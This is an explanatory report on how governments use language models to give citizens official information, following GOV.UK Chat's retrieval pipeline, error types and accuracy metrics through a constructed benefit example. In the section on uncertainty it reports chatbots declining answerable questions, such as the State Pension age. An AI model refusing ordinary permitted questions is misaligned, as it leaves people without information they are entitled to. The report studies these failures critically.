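# Language models in official information for citizens: accuracy, accessibility and human review

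## Official information and the two ways language models produce it

Official information is what a public body tells people about their rights, duties and services, whether on a web page, in a letter or leaflet, or over a helpline. In the past few years, governments have begun to produce some of it with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some governments let the public ask a chatbot questions. Others use a model to draft or simplify texts, which staff then check and publish. Both uses should be judged by whether people get correct information that they can use.

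A retired woman in Britain may wonder whether she qualifies for Pension Credit, a benefit that tops up low incomes after State Pension age. The UK government's press release for its own chatbot, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), includes "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" among its sample questions. The first part has the same answer for everyone, but the second depends on her income, her savings and whether she lives with a partner, since a couple can usually claim only once both partners have reached State Pension age. The amounts normally change every April. The department that pays the benefit decides her claim by its own rules, whatever she has read or heard elsewhere.

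A wrong answer about entitlement to a benefit can go unnoticed, whereas people discover most bad advice sooner or later. If a woman wrongly reads that she does not qualify for Pension Credit, she does not apply, so she gets no refusal letter and has no decision to appeal against. Claims can be backdated by three months at most, so a year's delay costs her nine months of money that she may never know she lost. A wrong "yes" can leave a claimant with an overpayment to return, and in immigration a wrong date can lead to someone losing the right to stay in the country. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models handle such questions, describes the likely harm from misinformation here as severe and "likely invisible". It also notes that these questions tend to be very specific to the person asking, which is why general answers often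 fall short.

### What a language model does, and two ways it goes wrong

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text, and it writes by predicting the next word or part of a word. The result is fluent and often true, but a sentence can read just like official guidance and still be wrong under this year's rules. Prediction alone does not distinguish such a sentence from a correct one.

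A hallucination is a false statement that a model made up and presents as fact, such as a savings limit that appears in no regulation. An omission is a missing condition, exception or deadline that makes an otherwise true answer misleading. For example, a chatbot might reply that Pension Credit is for people over State Pension age with a low income. This is a fair description of the benefit, but it would mislead a 70-year-old woman whose partner is 60, because it leaves out the condition about a partner's age. Omissions are harder to catch because a checker who compares the answer with the guidance line by line will find support for every line, and has to know the rules well enough to notice what is missing.

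### Live answers and reviewed texts

A live answer is a reply that a model writes for one person without an official reading it first. A reviewed text is one that a model drafted or rewrote and a person approved before publication. Both may use the same technology, but they differ in whether someone responsible for the rules has read the text before a citizen relies on it.

A live answer can address the woman's own circumstances, and she can ask a follow-up question. The system's makers can test it before launch and sample its conversations afterwards, but they cannot check her answer before she reads it. If it is wrong, she is probably the only person who has seen it. A reviewed text is the same for every reader, so an official can spend an hour checking it. It also stays in public view, where welfare advisers, journalists and colleagues can spot a mistake, and one correction fixes it for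 all later readers. But a mistake that the reviewer misses reaches everyone, and readers have to work out for themselves how the conditions apply to them.

Some uses fall in between. *New pilot trials AI translations of online govt resources* (Koh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Singapore began a pilot of Polyglot, a translation tool that lets people read government web pages in the country's four official languages. If staff have approved an English page but nobody checks the machine's Tamil version before it appears, the Tamil reader is in much the same position as someone who gets a live answer, because the approval covers only the English text.

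### Where governments stood in 2026

Live answers spread quickly during the year, though mostly in limited releases. In the UK, the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, had spent 18 months on two public pilots of a chatbot called GOV.UK Chat. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions. The service then switched the chatbot on in the government's phone app on 26 March without announcing it, and launched it officially on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions in the weeks between, with demand highest for answers on tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

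These are small numbers for a national service. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users in the week after the launch. On those figures, about one registered user in seventy had tried the chatbot before any publicity. Users must sign in and then opt in to use it. When readers asked for a version on the ordinary website, the Government Digital Service replied that it planned to explore one. In late August, the app's official page, *Download the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2025), still listed the chatbot among its features.

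CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026) reported on 21 August that Singapore was testing a chatbot meant to cover the whole government. The agencies in charge said the chatbot does not replace helplines or the officers who deal with the public. According to the Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service*, ServiceSG, the government technology agency GovTech and the ministry for digital development developed chat.gov.sg with the American company OpenAI. A person describes their situation in everyday language, and the chatbot summarises material from official websites, suggests schemes and links to the next step.

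The limits Singapore sets on its chatbot matter for questions like the Pension Credit one. According to SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*, the chatbot points people to support "based on your circumstances" but does not assess eligibility, for which they must go to the agency concerned. Its translations may also be inexact, because official terms do not always carry over into other languages. An administrator can easily distinguish a relevant scheme from one that a person qualifies for, but someone who has just typed in their income and family situation and received the name of a scheme may not. The British chatbot has the same difficulty. The Government Digital Service states that the chatbot does not attempt to give advice, yet the government's own sample question includes "would I get it?" The government's remedy is to send people to a separate eligibility checker.

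The United States opened America.gov, a website with a chatbot for federal information, on 29 September. Within days, the chatbot stopped answering some political questions (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*; The Straits Times, 2026, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*). Malaysia's MyGOV chatbot returned in August, almost a year after the first version went offline on the day testers found it describing a senior civil servant as a Filipino actor and model. Wong (2026), in *MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong*, found errors in the new version too.

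The best-documented case of reviewed text comes from INPS, Italy's national social security institute, which simplified more than 700 texts by hand and then tested a language model on the same work. The OECD's *Text Simplification for Citizens with GenAI* reports that by April 2025 the model had passed its evaluation and was moving from prototype into regular use, with staff reviewing what it wrote. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, describes a different use of the technology, a tool that simulates how different citizens would react to a draft message so that the officers responsible can look for misunderstandings before they release it.

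Chatbots are more visible to the public than pages drafted by a model, so these examples don't show that chatbots are more common. Governments announce a chatbot when it launches, but a page that a model drafted and an official approved looks like any other page. Nobody outside the agency will know a model was used unless the agency discloses it.

### How many people read with difficulty

The most recent international figures come from the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, carried out in 31 countries and economies. Adults aged 16 to 65 worked through reading tasks of increasing difficulty. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that on average 26% of them scored at Level 1 or below, the two lowest bands. The levels are as follows.

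| Level | Share of adults | What readers at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 9% | Understand single sentences and, in most cases, short simple paragraphs; pick out a word or number from a very short text |
| 1 | 17% | Find information on a single page of up to a few hundred words when the question closely matches the text |
| 2 | 31% | Use longer texts and simple websites; take more than one criterion into account |
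| 3 | 31% | Work through long or dense texts, compare pieces of information and ignore what is irrelevant |
| 4 | 11% | Handle long, abstract texts in which conditions affect the answer |
| 5 | 1% | The survey had no tasks hard enough to show this directly |

A reader at Level 1 could probably find the qualifying age for a benefit on a short page that used the same words as the question. She would probably struggle if a rule for couples, in another section behind a link, changed the answer. The OECD notes that conditional information is frequent in Level 4 tasks, and only 12% of adults reach Level 4 or 5. Some benefit rules are still within reach of other adults, since people at Level 2 can weigh more than one criterion. This suggests that the wording and arrangement of a rule can determine whether a reader understands it.

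The share of adults with low literacy varies widely between countries, including those now introducing these tools. In the OECD's *Percentage of adults who performed at each proficiency level in literacy*, the share at Level 1 or below is 17.6% in England, 27.6% in the United States, 29.7% in Singapore and 34.7% in Italy. Eligibility rules also contain many numbers, which people have trouble with too. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a later analysis of the same survey, counts 31% of adults as having low skills in either literacy or numeracy. These adults typically have difficulty with simple instructions and basic forms.

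The survey excludes people over 65, and so everyone old enough to claim Pension Credit. Its oldest group, aged 55 to 65, already reads less well than younger adults. The survey also includes recent immigrants who could not take the test because of the language. The OECD estimated their scores from a few basic facts that interviewers recorded. They made up only 1.7% of respondents, but nearly a third of them had education beyond secondary school. Some of them, such as an engineer who has just arrived in Denmark, may need a good translation far more than a simpler text.

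Public bodies have two established ways of writing for people who find official texts hard. Plain language uses familiar words, short sentences and a clear layout, with the main point first, so that the general public can find, understand and use the information. It should keep every condition that affects the reader. Easy Read is a much simpler format, made chiefly for people with learning disabilities and tested with them. It usually has one idea per sentence, with a picture beside it, and covers fewer points than the original. A plain-language page can replace the old page for everybody, while an Easy Read version normally accompanies the full one. A text that a language model has shortened until it looks simple may be neither plain language nor Easy Read.

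### The case for deployment

Chatbots might make government information and support easier to find. About 80,000 of GOV.UK's roughly 700,000 pages are guidance. A new parent may need several of these, on maternity pay, Child Benefit and childcare, and may not know that they all exist. A chatbot can draw on them together, at any hour. The press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* adds that retirees often miss out on financial support because they have not heard of it or find the process daunting. Someone who does not know a benefit's name cannot search for it by name, but can describe their situation to a chatbot.

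The telephone is the main alternative, and it is under strain. HM Revenue & Customs, the UK tax authority, takes about 100,000 calls a day, according to a government review cited by Computer Weekly. Ministers say that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions, which would free staff for complex cases, but the press release does not cite the research behind that estimate. People may still call with questions the chatbot could answer, because some want a person to look at their file and others lack a phone that can run the app. The government's promise to keep its helplines open matters to both groups.

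If the state offers no chatbot, people may turn to commercial ones. Majithia and colleagues consider it beyond doubt that people now ask commercial models about benefits and taxes, as they once asked advice bureaus and later used search engines, but they give no figure for how many. Surveys by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, offer indirect support: 54% of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and 75% of adults who are online read AI-written search summaries at least sometimes. Those figures cover every kind of use, but some of it probably concerns government services. It is therefore often fairer to compare an official chatbot with a commercial one than with a human official. An official chatbot can at least be limited to current guidance and link to it. Whether it does better in practice needs to be measured, and people may also rely on it more heavily because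 the government's name is on it.

The argument for reviewed text is more modest and probably easier to accept. INPS found that simplifying text by hand was slow and depended on scarce expertise, and a model can write a first draft for an expert to correct. A clearer page, with its exceptions stated where the reader needs them, also benefits people who don't read it, because it gives chatbots better source material. Commercial models frequently cite GOV.UK when someone asks them about British public services, as Majithia and colleagues note, and the official chatbots also build their answers from government pages.

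## How a government chatbot builds an answer, and where errors enter

A language model on its own may give outdated rules, so GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation. Software first finds relevant passages in a collection of government pages, and the model then writes its answer from those passages. When a fee or an age limit changes, a department edits the page and nobody has to retrain the model. The method prevents many errors, but each step can also introduce errors.

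The Government Digital Service has published blog posts, a transparency record and some of its engineers' working notes on GOV.UK Chat, so it is possible to follow one question through the system. The example used here is constructed, and neither the benefit nor the claimant exists. Suppose the government pays a Home Warmth Grant, and its page on GOV.UK has two sections:

- "Who can get it": you must be 66 or over and have lived in the UK for the past two years.
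- "If you have lived abroad": the two-year condition does not apply if you were abroad because you or your partner were serving in the armed forces.

Margaret has moved back to the UK from Cyprus, where the army had posted her husband. She types, "I'm 68 and moved back to the UK last year. Can I get the Home Warmth Grant?" She qualifies under the exception, but she doesn't mention the army, because she has no reason to think it matters.

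### Which pages the chatbot can use

The first steps happen before Margaret asks anything. *GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's transparency record from October 2025, describes a filter that removes document types likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot, leaving about 100,000 pages. *Message Queue consumption*, part of the engineers' documentation, adds that the search index accepts only English pages and drops any page that a department withdraws.

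A missing page can therefore cause a wrong answer. In *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, warns that the chatbot may not suit complex questions because it draws on the tax authority's public guidance but not on its more detailed manuals. If the armed forces exception appeared only in such a manual, no improvement to the search or the model would get Margaret the right answer.

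A page in the index can also be out of date. Whenever a department publishes a change, GOV.UK's publishing system sends a message to the chatbot's software, which updates the index. If the update fails for a reason the engineers anticipated, the software tries again. If it fails for any other reason, the software discards the message, because trying again probably won't work until someone fixes the code. The engineers get an error report, but until they act on it, the old text could stay in the index. Margaret might then read an age limit that the government had already changed, above a link to a page that gives the new limit.

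An index of official pages gives a chatbot some protection against outdated figures from elsewhere on the web. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, gives an example from staff at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Google's AI summary put the cost of setting up a charity at £40 by post or £13 online. The staff gave the correct fees as £124 and £100, which are the company registration fees from February 2026.

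### Splitting pages into passages

Software then cuts each page into passages, because a search can match a question more precisely to a short text than to a long page. The first version of the chatbot, in 2023, worked with whole pages. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that this version sometimes could not answer a question because the page was too long. The current version splits the 100,000 pages at their headings into about 700,000 passages. Each passage reaches the model with a description of its page and the headings above it.

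In March 2025 the engineers considered replacing their search with a Google product that could divide pages automatically, but only by length. They decided against it, partly because dividing them at headings lets the chatbot link to the exact part of a page (*Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval*, 2025).

A passage can become hard to find or understand once software separates it from the surrounding text. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system of this kind and sorted its mistakes into 16 types. When they asked it why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, the search missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred only to "the country". Attaching the headings to each passage should prevent some mistakes like this.

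It doesn't help Margaret, though, because the grant's main conditions and its exception are under different headings and so end up in different passages. The search can then find one without the other.

### Reading the question

When Margaret sends her question, software checks it for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells her. A model then checks for jailbreaking, which means trying to trick the chatbot into producing something inappropriate or harmful. The Government Digital Service reports that its safeguards stopped all 508 jailbreaking attempts during the two pilots.

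Next, a model classifies what she wants. The categories include greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The model then picks a way of responding from a fixed set. "Can I get the Home Warmth Grant?" is hard to classify. If the model treats it as a request for advice, the chatbot won't answer it and will suggest somewhere else to go, whereas treating it as a question about guidance leads the chatbot to search for an answer.

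The chatbot also uses earlier messages to interpret each question. This helps with follow-up questions, but if Margaret had just asked about her sister in Spain, details about the sister could affect the answer about Margaret. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guidance for users, suggests clearing the chat before starting a new subject and says this will make answers more accurate.

The most serious gap at this stage is that Margaret did not say in her question why she lived abroad. The chatbot has no access to her records, so she will get the right answer only if it asks her why, or if its answer includes the exception and she sees that it applies to her.

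### Finding the passages

GOV.UK Chat searches by meaning. An embedding model, a different kind of model from the one that writes the answers, has already turned every passage into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It now turns Margaret's question into numbers too, and the software retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. "Moved back to the UK" can therefore match "lived in the UK for the past two years", although the phrases share few words.

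A re-ranking step then reorders the results. The developers reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and worked with content specialists to give each type a weight, so that current and relevant guidance ranks highest. For example, a guide to a benefit could come above an old announcement about it.

However, the passages closest in meaning to a question may not include everything that affects the answer. Margaret's question closely matches the passage on who can get the grant. The passage with the exception is mostly about the armed forces, which she did not mention, so it could easily rank too low for the model to receive it.

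A search by meaning can also return a rule that doesn't apply where the user lives. Someone buying a first home in Cardiff might ask about stamp duty and get a passage on relief for first-time buyers. Stamp duty on homes applies in England and Northern Ireland, while Wales has its own tax, but the passage may not mention this if the explanation is under another heading.

Research suggests that search problems cause more errors than invented content does. Leung and colleagues' system got 832 of about 3,100 questions wrong in their main English-language test, which covered subjects such as finance, law and medicine. They used a model to sort the errors by type. The search had missed relevant passages in 229 cases, and the splitting had separated a passage from its context in 207. The answering model had misread what it was given in 178 cases and made something up in only 34. These counts are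 rough, because the sorting model agreed with human annotators about which stage was at fault only 57.8% of the time. But the annotators attributed errors to the search more often than the sorting model did, so the counts probably don't overstate the search errors. When the researchers improved the splitting and retrieved more passages, total errors fell to 534, although cases of invented content rose to 53.

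Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, found a similar pattern with questions about public services. They gave ten models from late 2025 and early 2026 4,097 multiple-choice questions on services in the United States, Canada and Australia, and let the models search the web. Whenever a model got a question wrong, the researchers supplied the correct official page and asked again. On average, 72.1% of the failures occurred because the model had not retrieved that page the first time. In about half of these cases it had not searched at all, and in the rest it had searched without finding the page. Average accuracy was lower for questions about local services (56.7%) than for those about federal services (65.6%). The researchers suspect that the models were trained on less local material.

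How a system searches also made a large difference. Searching once before answering improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over no search, while letting the models decide when to search, and search again if necessary, improved it by 10 points. GOV.UK Chat uses a filtered collection of official pages, so its figures could be quite different. Still, the result supports the Government Digital Service's plan for March 2027 to let the chatbot work in repeated steps instead of a single pass.

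### Writing and checking the answer

Suppose the search finds only the passage headed "Who can get it". The model receives this passage with an instruction to answer only from GOV.UK guidance, and writes: "To get the Home Warmth Grant you need to be 66 or over and to have lived in the UK for the past two years. As you moved back last year, you can't get it yet." The model has followed its instructions, since the first sentence repeats the passage and the second applies it to what Margaret typed. She may well wait another year to apply.

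Margaret could get the same answer even if the search found both passages. The model might omit the exception because she said nothing about the armed forces. It might also draw a false conclusion from a correct passage. Leung and colleagues asked their system how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The passages did not mention any fundraising that month, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. A benefits chatbot would make the same mistake if it told Margaret that the residence condition had no exceptions just because the passage didn't list any.

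Better search cannot prevent all of these errors. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, between 2.3% and 4.8% of each model's failures persisted even when the model had the correct page. In one case a model quoted the relevant text word for word and still gave the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the complicated conditions in official texts may partly explain these failures.

The models have improved considerably since the 2023 version of the chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. By October 2025, GOV.UK Chat was using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and its developers can move to newer models as they come out. A better model would probably misread fewer passages, but its answer to Margaret would still leave out an exception that the search had failed to find.

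A model that writes a web address piece by piece can also produce one that looks right but leads nowhere. The developers now give the model its material in a fixed, structured format and require it to answer in one too. They report that this makes the model cite the passages it used and avoid made-up links.

Before Margaret sees the answer, a model checks it against a list of rules. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, which the engineers last updated in April 2026, gives examples of what this check should catch: personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The transparency record adds language, tone and quality. A polite and lawful answer that leaves out an exception could pass this check.

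The answer then appears with links to the pages it is based on. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) explains that people can use these links to check an answer before acting on it, and the Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) confirms that every answer in the app has them. If Margaret opens the page and reads as far as the second section, she will find the exception, but a link straight to "Who can get it" might make her less likely to read on. The links help less when the search has missed the right page, since they lead only to pages that the model used.

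### Why an answer can match its source and still be wrong

Groundedness is the extent to which an answer keeps to the passages the model received. Margaret's answer is fully grounded but wrong. The Government Digital Service evaluates its chatbot on six criteria, and only some of them would reveal the problem.

| Criterion | What it requires | Margaret's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved content | Passes, because both sentences follow from the passage |
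| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | Passes, because it answers what she asked |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | Fails if the checker reads the whole page, which does not support a flat "no" |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | Fails, because the exception is missing |
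| Reliability | Answers and performance are consistent | One answer cannot show this, and the same mistake every time would count as consistent |
| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | Nothing in the wording would cause alarm |

Groundedness, accuracy and completeness can each fail separately. An answer that repeated an outdated age limit from the index would be grounded but inaccurate. If the model correctly added from its training that the grant was tax-free, the answer would be accurate but not fully grounded. "People normally need to have lived in the UK for two years" is grounded and accurate but incomplete for anyone who went abroad with the armed forces.

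Completeness also depends on who is asking. Most 68-year-olds don't need to know about the armed forces exception. An evaluator who sees only Margaret's question can't tell that she does, and might reasonably mark the answer as complete. Requiring every exception in every answer would solve this, but for a complicated benefit the answer could be as long as the page it summarises.

The criteria also use GOV.UK as the standard for accuracy, which is sensible for a chatbot that has to follow published guidance. However, if a page misstates or oversimplifies the law, an answer that repeats the mistake will still count as accurate.

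### What the chatbot does when it is uncertain

In the 2023 trial, the chatbot made things up mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. In the larger web pilot that followed, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question. The developers then let the chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous.

In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk argues for chatbots that ask clarifying questions before answering. Kowalczyk's team, which develops AI tools for the UK government, reviewed 200 real questions and answers from a system connected to GOV.UK. They found that a chatbot that answers immediately can misinterpret what people need and struggle when they ask for several things at once. But each clarifying question adds a step for the user, and Kowalczyk leaves open how to make answers more personal without asking too many questions.

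A check for ambiguity would not help Margaret, because her question is clear. The chatbot would need to ask why she had been abroad, and it would do so only if its search had already found the exception.

When GOV.UK does not contain a complete answer, the chatbot can give a partial one and point to the most relevant guidance. People get something useful straight away but have to find the rest themselves. Partial answers can also lower the chatbot's accuracy score, which the Government Digital Service most recently put at 90%. The service says "inaccurate" answers often cover only some aspects of the question.

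The chatbot can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. The Government Digital Service considers this better than giving misleading information. It reports that the chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope, so roughly one in eight gets no answer. Some of these refusals may be unnecessary. In one of Kowalczyk's examples, a person asked for the State Pension age, and the system replied that it did not have this information and suggested an online checker. Kowalczyk's improved answer begins with the age, which was 66 for most people at the time. A person who gets no answer still needs one and may phone the helpline, ask a commercial chatbot or give up, even if declining may seem safe to those who run the chatbot.

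For a rule like the one in the example, it would be better to state the condition and the exception together: "You normally need to have lived in the UK for the past two years, but not if you were abroad because you or your partner were serving in the armed forces." Margaret would see at once that the exception applied to her, without answering any more questions. But each exception makes the answer longer, and the search still has to find them all.

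### Speed against accuracy

GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer, according to the Government Digital Service's report on its pilots. More powerful models gave better answers but took longer, and the developers put accuracy first. Users found the wait acceptable but were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster replies.

*Output guardrails* (2024) describes how engineers designed a check on the chatbot's finished answers after tests exposed problems that they did not think better instructions to the model could solve. A separate check for each kind of problem would have been easier to inspect but slower and more expensive, so they chose a single combined check and accepted the risk that its more complex instructions might fail. They also recognised that false alarms would block good answers.

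Streaming, which shows the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, would shorten the wait, and users liked it in tests. But the current safeguards check the whole answer before anyone sees it, so with streaming people could read a sentence that the chatbot would otherwise have blocked. The developers will have to redesign some of the safeguards before they can introduce streaming, which they plan to do in March 2027.

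### Answers that officials write in advance

A government can avoid many of these errors if officials write and approve every answer beforehand. USAGov, the US government's public information service, did this in February 2019 with a chatbot called Sam, which dealt only with scams. USAGov's *Breaking into Artificial Intelligence* describes how staff interviewed 32 people who had contacted the service about scams and then drew a flowchart of every response and every route to it. Sam appeared on three web pages and could not yet respond to questions that people typed in their own words. In a little over a month it had more than 4,000 users, and 78% of them managed to ask their question and get an answer. This figure doesn't measure how many found the answer useful.

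A chatbot like Sam cannot hallucinate, because it only displays text that staff have written. It would also suit the Home Warmth Grant well. It could ask Margaret whether she was 66 or over and whether she had lived in the UK for the past two years. When she answered no to the second question, it could ask whether she had been abroad because of service in the armed forces. These three questions would give her the right answer without her having to know in advance which facts mattered.

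A chatbot like Sam can only answer questions that its flowcharts cover, and someone has to write a flowchart for each subject and revise it whenever the rules change. Staff can correct a single bad answer in minutes, but people with questions outside the flowcharts get no answer. GOV.UK Chat covers so many subjects that its developers have ruled out fixes for individual questions, and every improvement has to work across the whole range of guidance.

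A language model could make approved answers easier to reach by matching a person's own words to the most suitable answer, without writing anything itself. It could still choose the wrong one, and an approved answer that gave only the main rule would mislead Margaret as much as a generated one. But officials could read every possible answer before launch and test the matching with questions from real users. A government could also use approved answers or short questionnaires for the benefits where a mistake would cost people most, and let a model write the other answers.

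## How accuracy is measured, and what the figures mean

The Government Digital Service puts GOV.UK Chat's accuracy at 90%. The meaning of that figure depends on which questions people asked, who marked the answers and what counted as accurate. Researchers have also scored commercial chatbots on questions about government, and some of those scores are close to 90% but measure something else.

### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

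The first public pilot ran on the web, where 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. For the second, the Government Digital Service gave 641 people a test version of the phone app through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps, and they asked 2,670 questions in four weeks.

The team marked only some of the answers. In the web pilot, it scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, about one in 22. In the app study, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions (those that fall within government guidance).

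Much of the other research was about how people used the chatbot. In the web pilot, the team ran 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each, asked 15 people to keep a diary for a week and analysed 576 survey responses. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied with it. The app study lists only 45 survey responses, so these percentages probably represent 33 and 29 people. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy, because people may be happy with a wrong answer if it is clear and friendly.

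The team used subject experts and automated tools to grade the answers, including model judges, which are language models that grade another model's answers. According to the Government Digital Service's transparency record, the developers wrote test questions, each with an "ideal answer", and the judges score the chatbot's answers for precision, recall, relevance and groundedness. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes.

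A model judge can mark thousands of answers whenever the developers change something, which experts could not do. But a judge can be too lenient, and some research suggests that models give higher marks to their own writing. The software that runs these tests, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, can use Amazon's Nova models as judges. Anthropic's Claude writes the answers, so a Nova judge would at least not be marking its own.

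The experts assess accuracy and completeness separately. The pilot results combine everything into one accuracy figure, without showing how much of it comes from experts and how much from model judges.

### What "90% accurate" means

Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK. An answer that gives the right age limit for a benefit but doesn't cover the second half of the question can fail this test, and the Government Digital Service says "inaccurate" answers are often of this kind. The remaining 10% therefore includes invented facts, answers that are merely unfinished, and omissions as serious as the one that cost Margaret her Home Warmth Grant, so it is not a hallucination rate.

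The earliest benchmark was 76%, so inaccurate answers fell from 24 in 100 to 10 in 100. The developers credit both their own work and better underlying models. The two accuracy figures are comparable only if the questions and marking stayed much the same. A chatbot can also raise its accuracy by declining more of the difficult questions, so a fair comparison needs the answer rate at both dates. The published results include only the latest answer rate, 88% of in-scope questions.

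Accuracy and answer rate together give a better idea of what people receive. If people ask 100 in-scope questions, the chatbot answers 88 of them, and about 79 of those answers (90%) are accurate. Another nine are inaccurate or partial, and 12 questions get no answer. The figure of 79 is an estimate because it assumes that both rates apply to the same set of questions and that the 90% covers only questions the chatbot answered. The Government Digital Service does not confirm either assumption.

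Chance probably has little effect on the 90% figure. If it came from the 1,338 questions in the app study, random variation in which questions people asked would move it by less than two percentage points in either direction. It could depend much more on how strictly the assessors marked and how closely the testers resembled the public.

Even a low error rate produces many errors in a large service. If GOV.UK Chat took over half of the tax authority's daily calls (about 50,000 questions) and answered them all with 90% accuracy, about 5,000 answers a day would be inaccurate. Many of these might only be incomplete.

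### What an average hides

A chatbot with an average accuracy of 90% can do much worse on some topics. For example, it might correctly answer 95% of simple questions, such as how to renew a driving licence, but only 70% of questions that depend on personal circumstances. If 80 of every 100 questions are simple, it makes four errors on those and six on the other 20, so its overall accuracy is 90%. People with complicated questions are then six times as likely to get an inaccurate answer, but the average alone does not show this.

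Tax may be one of the harder topics. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, tried common tax questions on the chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest must file a tax return. But when the testers asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot answered no. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. The testers found accuracy below 90%, though their sample was small and they don't give an exact figure.

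The testers also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the heating payment. The chatbot replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." This is correct if the pension is the person's only income. But the charge applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so someone with another £3,000 from savings or rent would have to repay. The chatbot went on to suggest checking total income against the threshold, but LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line.

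The Times found a similar problem with a question about childcare, according to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*. The newspaper asked how a rise in income from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect a person's eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare. The chatbot reportedly said they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. Eligibility ends when a person expects an adjusted net income above £100,000. Someone on exactly £100,000 would still qualify, so the chatbot's conclusion could be right, but a little bank interest would take them over the limit. An assessor who checked only the conclusion might mark this answer as accurate.

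Testers chose these few examples, which can't show how often the chatbot makes such mistakes. But the examples suggest that its errors concern conditions and thresholds more than plain facts, which fits how the system finds and combines passages.

The average may also hide differences between groups. TestFlight runs only on Apple devices, and people who volunteer to test an unfinished app are probably more comfortable with technology than most. They may write clearer questions than someone who finds reading and writing difficult. An average over real questions also gives most weight to the most common ones, so a serious error on a less common topic, such as a benefit for bereaved parents, would barely change it.

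The Government Digital Service has reported "the same level of performance" since the soft launch in the app as in the recent pilot, but it has not published a separate figure for the app's first 15,000 questions.

### Scoring answers one claim at a time

Majithia and colleagues released CitizenQuery-UK, a public benchmark for the same kind of question, in February 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme, used to test different models in the same way. This one has 22,066 pairs of questions and answers based on GOV.UK pages, on subjects including benefits, childcare and driving.

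The researchers collected the text of 2,781 pages and had a language model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and answers from each, rather than using questions people had actually asked. They told it to imagine askers of different ages, incomes, levels of education and parts of the UK. To make the questions sound natural, they showed it examples based on posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. The researchers mark other models against these answers, which average about 500 characters.

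The marking has three steps:

1. A small classifier checks whether the model answered at all. If the model declined, the researchers record an abstention and don't mark the answer. An answer with a disclaimer still counts as an answer.
2. A language model splits the answer into single claims. "You must be 66 or over and live in the UK" becomes two claims. The researchers split the reference answer into facts in the same way.
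3. A model judge compares each claim with the reference facts and decides whether they support it.

Three formulas turn the results into a score, where K is the number of facts in the reference answer:

- Precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer
- Recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. A model that makes one safe claim and stops will have high precision but low recall, while one that adds a lot of unsupported material will have low precision.

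Suppose the reference answer about the Home Warmth Grant contains eight facts. A model's answer makes 12 claims, and the judge finds support for nine. Precision is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. Recall would be 9 ÷ 8, which is more than 1, so the formula caps it at 1. F1@K is then 2 × 0.75 × 1 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.857.

The F1@K score of 0.857 describes one answer, in which a quarter of the claims lacked support. It does not mean that 85.7% of answers were accurate. Under the stricter rule for GOV.UK Chat, an assessor might well reject the whole answer, so the 90% for GOV.UK Chat cannot be compared with an average F1@K of 0.87.

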